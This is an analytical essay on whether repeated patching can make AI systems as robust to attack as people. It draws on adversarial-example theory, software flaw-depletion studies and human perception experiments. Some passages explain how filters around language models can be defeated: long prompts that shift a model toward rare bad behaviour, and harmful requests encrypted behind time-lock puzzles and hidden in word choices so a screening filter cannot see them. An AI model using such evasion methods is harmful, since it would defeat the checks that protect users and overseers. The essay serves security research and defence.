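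The simplest case treats pictures as points on the surface of a sphere. On the Earth, about 5% of the northern hemisphere lies within 320 km of the equator, or about 0.05 of the Earth's radius. On a sphere in 10,000 dimensions, more than 99.999% of a hemisphere lies within that same fraction of the radius. If a classifier labelled the whole northern hemisphere "cat", a small change to nearly any cat picture could make it lose that label.

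Moving the border wouldn't help. A result called the isoperimetric inequality implies that, of all regions covering half a sphere, a hemisphere grows the least when one adds a strip of a given width around its edge. Any other border of this kind would leave at least as many points nearby. From this, Shafahi and colleagues derive a bound for any class whose label covers at most half the sphere. Let ε be the length of the step, with the radius equal to 1. The probability that a random example is already misclassified, or that a step of ε can change its label, is at least

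1 − V × √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

V measures how tightly the examples cluster, and equals 1 if they are spread evenly. For n = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and V = 1, all but about two examples in a million are vulnerable.

Real pictures are far from evenly spread, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. If V were a million in this example, the bound would be negative and therefore uninformative. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) attaches the same condition to the result for ordinary images. The probability approaches certainty as the number of dimensions grows, provided the crowding stays within a fixed limit.

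Shafahi and colleagues show how much depends on that condition. Replacing each pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of identical pixels adds dimensions, but it doesn't change the best robustness that any classifier could achieve, once the size of the alterations is rescaled to match. Classifiers of small colour photographs, with 3,072 pixel values, were much easier to attack than classifiers of enlarged digits, with 3,136, even after adversarial training. This suggests that the complexity of the pictures matters much more than the number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and how one measures an alteration.

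The theorem covers every way of dividing the space into labels, including a person's. If its conditions hold for some set of pictures, a person who had to label every possible picture would also be vulnerable to alterations of the same size. Some of these alterations would hardly count as tricks. For example, erasing part of the loop of a 9 can turn it into a 4. A classifier that then changes its answer to 4 is right, but the theorem counts this as a successful attack.

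Small error rates can have surprisingly large effects in such spaces. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the origins of adversarial examples, describes a network trained on a million examples to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. It made no mistakes in 10 million tests, but there were still points on each sphere that it misclassified.

The isoperimetric inequality helps explain why rare mistakes matter. Suppose a classifier is wrong about one point in a million on the 10,000-dimensional unit sphere. At least half of all points then lie within 0.05 of a mistake, while two random points are typically about 1.4 apart. For half the points to be more than 0.1 from a mistake, the error rate would have to fall below about one in 10^23. If real inputs behaved like this, a patch that removed 90% of the errors would hardly increase how far an attacker has to move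 an input to reach a mistake.

The original study, *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), concludes that such a result wouldn't make defence impossible, but would require the model to become more accurate on inputs it hasn't seen. People make mistakes too, so the same calculation would apply to them in a space of this kind. We can't tell how far models or people fall short of the limit without knowing how closely photographs or sentences resemble points on a sphere.

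### Useful but fragile features

Geometry shows why weak spots might be common, but not why an alteration that fools one network often fools another. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* discusses an explanation by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who hold that networks learn real patterns that people overlook. For example, a texture too faint for people to see might occur more often in photographs of birds than of bicycles. A network that uses the texture would do better on ordinary photographs, but an attacker could add it to a photograph of a bicycle to make the network mistake the bicycle for a bird.

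They tested this by training a network entirely on adversarial examples. In the essay's illustration, photographs of birds are altered so that an existing network classifies them as bicycles, and photographs of bicycles are altered so that it classifies them as birds. A new network is then trained on the altered photographs, using the existing network's classifications as labels. Every label looks wrong to a person, but the new network does well on unaltered photographs, so the alterations must contain information that helps to tell birds from bicycles.

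This explains why attacks carry over between networks, since different networks can learn the same patterns from similar photographs. It also suggests that patching can make a network less accurate on ordinary pictures, because the network has to stop relying on patterns that help it classify them. But it doesn't prove that adversarial examples are permanent. If training could make a network ignore the patterns that people ignore, this source of weakness would disappear. People presumably use some fragile patterns of their own, so even a network that used exactly the same patterns as people might not be perfectly robust.

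The essay quotes a 2018 disagreement over whether training can do this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, expected the usual training methods to leave "weird squiggles" in what a system learns. He thought a powerful intelligence could find them and that no feasible amount of computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought the most reasonable guess was that adversarial training would make a large enough model robust, given enough data. The essay leans towards Christiano's view, because alterations designed to fool hardened image classifiers also changed what people saw. None of the theorems settles the disagreement, which is about what training can achieve with a realistic amount of data and computation.

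### Rare behaviour and weak filters

Language models raise a problem that the geometric theorems don't address. Yotam Wolf and colleagues are known for the result that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, a long enough prompt can still bring it out. A simplified version of the argument treats the model as a mixture of two writers. With a small probability α, it continues a text as a badly behaved writer would, and otherwise as a well-behaved one. By Bayes' rule, a prompt changes the odds of getting the bad writer as follows:

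odds after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × (probability that the bad writer produces the prompt)/(probability that the good writer does)

Suppose that α is one in a million, and that the bad writer is twice as likely as the good one to produce each sentence of the prompt. Twenty sentences multiply the odds of the bad writer by 2^20, or about a million, which makes the two writers about equally likely. If a patch makes the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only about ten more sentences.

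All this assumes that the model behaves like such a mixture and that some sentences keep shifting the odds. Under these assumptions, the argument shows that a fairly short prompt exists, but not how much effort it would take to find one. A developer could avoid the problem by removing the behaviour completely. A strict limit on prompt length would also help, but would interfere with many legitimate uses.

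Of these arguments, this one most plausibly identifies a weakness that people don't share. In the simplified version, the model treats the attacker's text as evidence about whose writing it is continuing, whereas a person who reads a dishonest letter doesn't normally conclude that she is dishonest herself. Still, people can change gradually under pressure, as victims of long confidence tricks do, and a different kind of training might teach a model to keep the attacker's words separate from its own character. So even here, the difference between people and models depends on an assumption about how models work, which experiments would have to confirm.

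Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no efficient filter in front of the model can catch such prompts. They assume that innocent prompts are varied, and that the filter has much less computing time than the model and has no access to the model's internals when checking a prompt. They also assume that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which are calculations that the person who sets them can do quickly but everyone else has to do slowly.

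The setter of such a puzzle multiplies two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, to get 33. The solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 33 at each step. This gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and so on, ending at 16. Squaring ten times means raising 2 to the power 1,024. The setter, who knows the primes, can take a shortcut by replacing that exponent with its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. Cryptographers believe that when the primes are enormous and the number of squarings is very large, nobody can take a shortcut without knowing the primes.

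In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of such a puzzle as the key. The result looks like random bits. The attacker then writes an innocent-looking message, using these bits to make arbitrary choices, such as whether to write "big" or "large". A model built for the purpose recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this message from an innocent one. Writing the message takes about as much computation as writing an innocent one.

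Ball and colleagues show that a filter that rewrites prompts to scramble the hidden bits can also fail, if a model's text can be marked in a way that survives the rewriting. They also prove a theorem about filters that check outputs, which assumes that the harm in an output can be hidden behind a puzzle.

They acknowledge that the model in their main proof is contrived. Nobody has shown that ordinary chatbots decode messages this way, and the theorem doesn't establish whether filters work on the models people use. They defend the contrived example by pointing to a flaw in Ethereum, a system for running financial contracts on a blockchain, that had seemed artificial until a thief used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. They conclude that developers can't rely on outside filters alone and have to build good judgement into the model itself.

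The theorem is about a weak reader screening messages for a stronger one, and it would hold if both were people. For example, a mailroom clerk who skims the director's letters can't detect a code that only the director has time to work out.

### Making weaknesses too expensive to find

Vassilev still thinks AI systems are worth defending despite his proof, which he notes does not show how to find an attack. In NIST's announcement, he describes the aim as making new exploits require more than "attackers' resources" to find. He recommends that red teams constantly search for new attacks, that developers update the guardrails against what they find, and that organisations limit the damage from successful attacks and prepare to recover quickly. He is encouraged by conventional software, where finding and using a previously unknown flaw has often taken the resources of a state, though he thinks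 the richness of human language makes AI systems harder to protect.

Shafahi and colleagues similarly suggest that even if adversarial examples exist for an image classifier, they might be too hard for an attacker to compute. In Ball and colleagues' argument, computational difficulty helps the attacker instead, because it hides the harmful request from the filter. Assuming that a calculation is hard can therefore help either side, depending on who has to do it.

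A criminal who wants money has no reason to attack if the attack costs more than it brings in. Suppose that finding a new attack costs $50,000 and each successful use earns $20. The attacker breaks even after 2,500 uses, so if the developer blocks the attack after 1,000, the attacker loses $30,000. Fast patching could therefore deter such criminals even if each new version were as easy to fool as the last. It would be less of a deterrent to a government seeking secrets, which may be willing to spend more than the secrets would sell for. Patching would stop such a government only if it made attacks cost more than the government could afford.

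Amer and colleagues point out that a low average error rate doesn't limit the losses that attackers cause. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds 10% of the time and, when successful, causes at least $1,000 of damage, the average loss is at least one cent per use, however rarely the guard makes mistakes with honest customers. A bank could compare that figure with its losses from customers who deceive its staff.

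Vassilev's aim is achievable only if attacks become harder to find as developers fix the earlier ones. Whether they do depends on how many weaknesses remain and how quickly people discover them, and none of these theorems contains either number.

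## Whether repeated patching uses up the weaknesses

Software engineers often think of a program as containing a pool of hidden flaws. The pool shrinks as testers find flaws and developers fix them, unless new flaws are added. This model is a useful starting point for thinking about AI systems, though it fits them less well.

Suppose that testers search at random and that each flaw has its own rate r, so that finding it takes 1/r hours on average. The chance that nobody has found it after t hours is exp(−rt). If developers fix every flaw as soon as somebody finds it, the expected number of new finds per hour is

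Σ rᵢ × exp(−rᵢt)

where the sum runs over all the flaws i in the original pool. An equally skilled attacker who started searching at time t would find flaws at the same rate. If testers are finding a new flaw every 200 hours, he will need about 200 hours to find a way in.

### When the pool empties and when it doesn't

If a program has 100 flaws that each take an average of 100 hours to find, testers find about one an hour at first. After 500 hours they find one every 150 hours, and after 1,000 hours one every 22,000 hours, because there is less than a 1% chance that any flaw remains. When all flaws are equally hard to find, the discovery rate falls exponentially and patching uses up the weaknesses.

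A second hypothetical pool has 70 flaws in seven groups of ten. Flaws in the first group take an hour each to find, those in the second take ten hours, and so on up to a million hours. A new flaw turns up about every 2 hours after 10 hours of testing, every 21 hours after 100, and every 213 hours after 1,000. The rate of discovery is roughly inversely proportional to the time spent testing, so after ten times as much testing, the next flaw takes about ten times as long to find. This pool started with fewer flaws than the first, but it still has more than 30 left after 1,000 hours.

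In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson applied this 1/t law to security flaws. Engineers already knew from the history of IBM's mainframe software that a large program needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for 100,000 hours between failures. Part of the explanation is that, for a given t, r × exp(−rt) has a maximum of about 0.37/t, reached when r equals 1/t. So if a pool starts with N flaws and nobody adds new ones, it can never produce more than about 0.37N/t finds per hour, whatever the mixture of rates.

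That ceiling means little when N is enormous. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws that each take a billion hours to find, so testing turns up one about every 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours removes only about 1,000 flaws, or 0.1% of them, and an attacker still needs about 1,000 hours to find another. Because the flaws are all equally hard to find, the rate of discovery falls exponentially, but it takes almost 700 million hours of testing to halve.

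The pool of flaws may also refill. Suppose a new version comes out every 1,000 hours and adds five flaws. Finds will eventually settle at about five per 1,000 hours, because the pool grows until testers find flaws as fast as developers add them. In a later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson describes a similar rough balance, in which the new code in each release cancels out the gains from fixing the old. Faulty fixes are less of a problem than new versions, up to a point. If one fix in five creates a new flaw, a pool of 100 flaws takes about 125 fixes to empty. If fixes create one new flaw each on average, the pool never shrinks.

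A rate that settles above zero may still be low enough to match people. If a con artist needs 50 hours to find a way of deceiving a clerk, and an equally skilled attacker needs 200 hours to find one against the AI system that replaces her, the system has passed the human level on this measure, even though its developer will never finish patching it. When weaknesses differ widely in how quickly they are found, reaching the human level depends on how much testing the developer does. In the example, raising the attacker's search from 213 hours to about 2,100 would take 9,000 more hours of testing.

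### What a patch removes from an AI model

Which of these pools an AI model resembles depends partly on how much each patch removes. For example, the bookshop's chatbot gives away the endings of novels when a customer asks for a school play. If the developer blocks that exact message, the pool loses only one of an enormous number of inputs, and the customer can reword the request. If retraining teaches the chatbot to keep endings secret in any kind of writing, the patch removes a whole class of attacks.

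Many patches probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose each patch stops 90% of the wordings that still work. A customer who needed one hour to find a working request before any patch would need ten hours after the first patch and a hundred after the second. A single imperfectly patched weakness can therefore produce the same pattern as a pool of weaknesses with widely spread rates.

Anderson gives two examples of flaws that come in classes. When he wrote, most of the flaws reported in operating systems involved stack overflows, in which a program writes data beyond the space reserved for it. This may have helped attackers at first, since they could bombard a program with unsuitable inputs and watch what happened. Later it helped defenders, who built tools against the whole class. The other example is the processors that banks use to protect the PINs of cash cards. No attacks on them were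 published for about 20 years because few outsiders examined them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

A patch can also open a new weakness. Suppose the bookshop trains its chatbot to ignore customers' instructions but obey the staff. The chatbot may then obey any customer who claims to work there. As with faulty software fixes, repeated patching still uses up the weaknesses if this happens rarely, but adds to them if each patch opens more than one new weakness on average.

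A developer that replaces the model can train the new one to resist old attacks, but only those that somebody has found, and the new model may have weaknesses that the old one lacked. In the 70-flaw example, 1,000 hours of testing raised the time needed to find the next flaw to 213 hours, but that time would fall back to about five minutes if the new model inherited none of the fixes.

Making flaws harder for everyone to find doesn't necessarily help the defender. If every flaw becomes five times harder to find, attackers need five times as long to find a given flaw, but testers also remove fewer flaws in the same time. Anderson shows that under the 1/t law the two effects cancel in the long run, so the defender gains only from an advantage that attackers don't share. OpenAI's hope of finding weaknesses first rests on such advantages. If those advantages made its testers ten times as fast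 as outsiders, outsiders would need about ten times as long as the testers to find the next flaw.

### The record of ordinary software

Public records of software flaws go back decades, so researchers can check whether patching leaves fewer to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla used a 2003 copy of a US government index of reported flaws. He counted the flaws discovered in each quarter after release for four products, Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 flaws each. None showed a clear decline. He also grouped 1,391 flaws from a larger set of programs by the year each first appeared in released software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group declined convincingly. When he pooled all the flaws, a method he considered biased towards finding a decline, the number remaining halved only about every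 three years.

Rescorla couldn't rule out that flaws were found at a constant rate. This doesn't show that the rate was constant, since a slow decline is easy to miss with only a few dozen flaws per product. Still, it made him doubt that publishing routine flaws did any good, because attackers learn about a published flaw before many users have installed the fix. This problem is smaller for an AI model that runs only on its developer's servers, where the developer can patch every copy without telling anyone.

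In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter looked for a decline in flaw reports where it seemed most likely, in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They covered fifteen versions over seven and a half years and traced each of 140 reported flaws to the version that introduced it. They found that 87 of the flaws had been there from the start of the study. People reported 58 of these original flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. But it took at least 2.6 years for half of the original flaws to be found.

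They then fitted seven standard models of reliability to the gaps between reports. The exponential models failed, and only Musa's logarithmic model, in which the rate of finds eventually falls roughly in inverse proportion to time, fitted acceptably. Under this model, the estimated time between finds of original flaws roughly doubled, from 20 days to 42, over seven and a half years of work by a team devoted to security.

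Such estimates depend on how long the record is. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found an earlier and faster decline in OpenBSD in a smaller data set, but Ozment added a note asking readers to use the newer analysis instead. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became more secure, but today's developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Old flaws seem to be slowly running out while new code keeps adding more.

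All these studies have a serious weakness: they count flaws without knowing how hard anyone looked. Reports might fall because flaws are scarce or because people have lost interest in an old program. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people contributing security fixes to Mozilla changed in proportion to the number of fixes, so the number of fixes may partly reflect how many people were contributing. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge the problem and suggest that the cost of finding a flaw may be a better measure than the number of reports.

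Another way to judge the size of a pool of flaws is to see how often two searchers find the same one. For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, each a piece of code that took advantage of a flaw with no public fix. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. CyberScoop reports that the figure was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

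These figures suggest that the pools of flaws were large, or at least that different groups searched different parts of them. The figures may overstate this, because they leave out cases where a rival found the same flaw and kept it secret. The collection is also small and may not be typical. But if the figures are roughly right, fixing every flaw that one's own testers find eliminates surprisingly few of the flaws that a competent attacker has found separately.

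The same comparison would be easy to make for an AI model. Suppose one red team finds 50 weaknesses, another finds 40, and only 4 are the same. The first team found a tenth of the second team's weaknesses, so it probably found about a tenth of all the weaknesses, which would put the total at around 500. The true number is likely to be higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. The estimate also assumes that the teams work independently. Anderson notes that a program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it at length, and then a new tester can quickly find several bugs.

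### When AI tools search for the bugs

In 2026, AI tools began finding flaws in ordinary software in large numbers. hiblick, writing six weeks into a wave of discoveries nicknamed the "Vulnpocalypse", expects it to leave the network safer and thousands of easy bugs fixed. This is an informed opinion, but thousands of fixes don't show that mature programs are running out of flaws, because a much faster search would produce a burst of discoveries almost regardless of how many flaws there were.

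After 1,000 hours of human testing on the 70-flaw program, the next flaw takes 213 hours to find. An AI tool that searches 100 times as fast would at first find a flaw about every two hours. After 90 hours it would find one only every 21 hours, and the crisis would seem to be ending. But an attacker with the same tool would also need only 21 hours, a tenth of what an attacker needed before the tool existed. Defenders would have to run the tool for about 990 hours in total to raise an attacker's time back to 213 hours. Evidence of depletion would be fewer finds per hour of computation with the same tool, and hiblick gives no such figures.

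Even a clear result for software would not settle the question for AI models, because the two are repaired so differently. When a programmer finds that a program fails to check the length of a message, she adds the check, and the rest of the program usually behaves as before. The fix also tends to stay. At least 61% of the lines in the last version of OpenBSD that Ozment and Schechter studied were unchanged since the first. A trained model has no single line to correct, because its behaviour comes from a vast number of parameters acting together, and retraining shifts many of them at once. Retraining can protect against attacks that nobody has tried yet, whereas adding a length check in one part of a program does not fix a missing check in another. But it can also fail to stop a reworded version of the attack it targeted, or change how the model responds to something unrelated.

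It isn't clear what should count as one flaw. Ozment and Schechter struggled to decide whether related reports described one flaw or several, even though they could look at the faulty code. With a chatbot, two jailbreaks that look quite different may exploit the same tendency, and the same jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next. The comparison with software is closer for the filters and restrictions around a model when these are ordinary programs, because a developer can correct them line by line.

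### The cost of the next attack

Measuring how much work each successive attack takes avoids much of the trouble over counting. Researchers would have to patch the system after each attack and keep the attackers' skill constant. The work would then rise differently in the three kinds of pool. In the program with 100 equally hidden flaws, the first takes an hour to find, the 51st takes two hours, the 91st takes ten and the last takes 100. In the program with widely spread rates, the work grows by about 26% with each find, or tenfold every ten finds. If new versions keep adding flaws, the work rises for a while and then levels off, perhaps dropping sharply with each release.

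Holding the attackers' skill constant is difficult. A team that attacks the same system for months gets better at it. Using a fixed attack program avoids this, but the developer may end up patching only the tricks that program uses. Prices in a market for newly found flaws could reveal the cost of finding them, as Schechter once proposed, but when he and Ozment wrote, the organisations buying flaws weren't sharing what they paid.

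One partial solution is to keep the old version and have new attackers try both. Suppose last year's attackers took 20 hours to break the old version, and this year's take 20 hours to break the new one but only 5 to break the old one. Then the patches have made the system four times as hard to attack, and the attackers have become four times as good. Without the test on the old version, patching would seem to have achieved nothing. A series of such tests could show whether patching is using up the weaknesses even while the attackers improve. Researchers have come closest to this with a Go program, which they patched and attacked again over nine rounds. For released chatbots, there are so far only scattered records of how long testers needed to find a jailbreak.

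## Experiments with image classifiers and human viewers

Researchers have been attacking image classifiers with altered pictures, and repairing them, since 2013, and have shown some of those pictures to people. The most direct estimate of how close training can bring a machine to human robustness comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they forecast that robustness from the usual kind of patch will level off near the human score, but that reaching that level would be too expensive for anyone.

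### Training against the worst case

The patch is adversarial training. Write x for a picture, y for its correct label, f for the network and θ for the network's parameters. The loss L is a number that rises as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. Training looks for the parameters that achieve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

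Here δ is the attacker's alteration, and the condition limits the change in each pixel value to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, or about 3%. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the patch.

Given a training picture of a horse, the program first changes every pixel value by a small random amount. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss, and moves the value 2 levels in that direction. If a value ends up more than 8 levels from the original, the program pulls it back to the limit, so a value that started at 100 and has reached 107 can only go up to 108. After ten rounds, the program adjusts the parameters to make the network more likely to label the altered picture "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues used a version that also trains the network to give the same output with and without the alteration.

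The program computes each attack afresh against the current network, so the network can't succeed by memorising old attacks, as the junk-mail filter did. But adversarial training takes about 27 times as much computation per picture as running the network on it, mostly because of the ten rounds of attack. Ordinary training takes about three times as much as running the network.

### From 44% to 74%

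The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. If someone finds a stronger attack on a network, the leaderboard also records the lower score.

An ordinary network labels about 95% of the unaltered pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones. An influential adversarially trained network, published in 2018, labeled 44% of the attacked pictures correctly. Better methods and more training data raised the best score to about 66% in 2020 and 71% in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues then reached 73.71% with a network of 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million pictures, nearly all synthetic.

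That was still the record in a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the network first in June. *MeanSparse* (2024) added a step to the same network that blocks small variations in its internal signals, which raised its score under AutoAttack to 75.28%. But an attack that worked around the added step lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

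Harder tasks are much further from a solution. With 100 kinds of object instead of ten, the top-ranked network on RobustBench labels only 42.66% of images correctly under attack. Larger, more general models are also vulnerable. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) cites a test in which attacks on a reasoning model that accepts pictures still succeeded 39% of the time with the most thinking time shown.

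Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the ten most robust networks were on average about 6 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary network. On a benchmark with 100 kinds of object instead of 10, the gap was 21 points. Part of this gap arises because the robust networks often have weaker designs. But when Bunzel compared networks of the same or a similar design, the robust ones were still 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on average, depending on the benchmark. A developer whose customers rarely face attackers may reasonably stop well short of the highest robustness that training can achieve.

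### A ceiling near 90%

To find out where the scores were heading, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They fitted several formulas to the results. If the synthetic pictures were statistically indistinguishable from real ones, the main formula would be

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data grow, but the 0.48 remains. They also found that accuracy under attack falls almost in a straight line as this loss rises:

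accuracy ≈ 1.26 − 0.75 × loss

A loss of 0.48 corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%, so the formula predicts that no amount of scaling will get beyond that.

Progress towards the ceiling is also slow. Under the formula, halving the part of the loss that scaling can remove takes about 370 times as much computation, even when it is divided optimally between N and D. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching the human level would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI processors. That is several hundred million times as much computation as their record-holding network needed.

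The forecast has held so far, but it has not been tested severely. The formula implies that, with synthetic pictures as good as those used in 2024, ten times as much computation would add only two or three points. No new record has been set in two years, which fits that prediction but could also reflect a loss of interest in the benchmark. A proper test would require training a much larger network and comparing its score with the formula's prediction.

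The 90% ceiling is less certain than the finding that progress is slow. The estimate extrapolates over many orders of magnitude from networks that all shared one basic design, and it assumes perfect synthetic pictures. With the pictures available, the same formula levels off at about 84%, while another formula that fits the experiments well gives a limit nearer 87% for perfect pictures. These limits all apply to existing training methods. Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient methods and better designs, which could follow a different curve.

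### Three people and 2,629 pictures

If even unlimited computation leaves a tenth of the pictures mislabelled, perhaps those pictures no longer have a right answer. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best network got wrong under attack and showed the altered versions to three members of their own team. The three worked at their own convenience over several days. They labelled each altered picture and stated their confidence, then did the same for the originals.

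On average, they labelled about 1,675 of the altered pictures correctly. Nobody showed them the 7,371 pictures that the network had got right. If they had labelled all of those correctly too, their score would have been

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.46%

which is very close to the ceiling in the main formula.

Some of the alterations had changed what the picture showed. One horse, for example, now looked to people like something else. Three people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, labelled the pictures. The researchers counted a picture as valid only if at least one person had labelled it correctly with high confidence or at least two of the four labellers had got it right. Of the 2,629 pictures, 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. In the rest, they couldn't clearly see any object of the right kind.

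When people also see a dog in such a picture, a network that calls it a dog isn't making a mistake that a person would have avoided. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and the people's to 96.46%, but the gap between them stays at about 17 points. The network still fails on about 1,900 pictures that at least some people can label, so it isn't close to being human-robust in Tseng and colleagues' sense.

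The 90% for people deserves more caution than the 74% for the network because it comes from only three people, who belonged to the team that made the forecast and knew the collection well. Some of their mistakes also had little to do with the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy was 25% lower on the altered pictures than on the originals, which implies that people mislabelled roughly 300 to 400 of the originals too. That would account for about a third of the errors in the remaining 10%.

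A more serious problem is that the computer adjusted each picture until this particular network failed, and people then saw the result. GPT-4 correctly labelled 44% of the pictures that had fooled the network, but the researchers warn that this doesn't make it more robust than the network, because nobody had optimised the pictures against GPT-4. Nobody had optimised them against people either. An attacker who could do so would presumably fool people more often, so 90% is an upper limit on these three viewers' robust accuracy at this size of alteration.

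This makes the agreement between the two 90% figures less impressive. The human score depends on which network was used to produce the alterations. If the researchers had used pictures aimed at an ordinary network, people would probably have recognised nearly all of them. Attackers might need more deceptive pictures to fool a future network that is more robust, and the human score could then fall below 90%. It also depends on the 8-level limit, which is a convention. A limit of 1 level would leave almost every picture recognisable, and a limit of 255 would let the attacker replace the horse with a photograph of a dog.

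### Pictures that fool people

Nobody can calculate how each pixel affects a person's answer, so researchers build alterations using networks and test whether they also fool people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues used ten networks at once, reasoning that an alteration is more likely to fool another kind of viewer if it fools many networks. They also gave each network a filter that blurs a picture towards its edges, as the eye does.

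Their 38 subjects saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The alterations changed pixel values by 32 levels, which was visible but not enough to change what an unhurried viewer would call the picture. As a control, the researchers added the same alterations upside down, which degrades a picture about as much without lining up with what is in it.

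Most subjects did worse with the real alterations than with the upside-down ones. This was true of 22 of 35 subjects for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. Chance would give about half. In another test, neither of the available answers was right. For example, subjects saw an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". People picked the attacker's label more often than chance would predict, so the alterations steered their answers and didn't merely blur the pictures. But the effect generally disappeared when there was no time limit.

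Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for this. The brain has many feedback connections that these networks lack, and those connections may protect people who have enough time. Alternatively, unhurried people may be just as easy to fool, but with alterations that attacks on these networks don't find.

Later work suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), by a team that included most of the earlier one, found that subtler alterations also affect people. The effects can be as small as the 2% or 3% bias described in the FAR.AI talk.

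Alterations had much larger effects when researchers made them with adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs and showed each for 200 milliseconds to people recruited online, who chose among nine kinds of animal. Alterations made with an ordinary network had almost no effect. The largest alterations tested in the main experiment, when made with an adversarially trained network, stopped people from giving the original label about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong animal, people reported that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. People also made mistakes in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, which did not limit viewing time.

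Gaziv and colleagues limited the total size of the change to an image and let the program choose where to make it. Spread evenly, the largest permitted change would have moved every pixel value by about 8% of its range, compared with 3% in the CIFAR-10 test. The effect on people was surprising because random changes of the same total size hardly affect them, so they had seemed immune to changes this large.

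The difference between the two kinds of network fits the theory of fragile features. Once adversarial training has made a network rely less on patterns that people overlook, an attacker has to alter features that people also use. The network's remaining weaknesses therefore become more like human ones, a change that the success rate doesn't measure.

Gaziv and colleagues also come closest to a fair measurement of the remaining gap between networks and people. They showed the same altered images to people and to a second robust network, which had the same design as the attacked network but was trained separately, so the attack directly targeted neither the people nor the second network. The alterations had to be about twice as strong for people to make as many errors as the second network. The comparison still favours people somewhat, because the second network is much more similar than a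 brain is to the network used to produce the attack.

Animal experiments support the same conclusion. According to Gaziv and colleagues, Guo and others reported in 2022 that single neurons deep in the primate visual system were about as sensitive to adversarial alterations as the corresponding units of adversarially trained networks. If that is right, people's greater stability must come from how the brain combines signals from many neurons, or from later stages of processing, rather than from unusually stable neurons.

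### Whether seeing like a person makes a network safer

Evidence is mixed on whether networks can be made robust by making them resemble people more. Across large collections of networks, overall similarity to human vision correlates only weakly with robustness. Some specific measures predict robustness much better, notably those of whether a network relies on texture or shape.

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) measured how much they had to alter a picture to change the answers of 283 networks, and whether the alterations fell on the parts that people use to recognize what it shows, such as an animal's face. More accurate networks needed larger alterations (a correlation of 0.70), but those alterations fell less on the parts that people use (−0.53). Ordinary progress in accuracy was therefore making networks harder to fool, but also making their failures less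 like people's.

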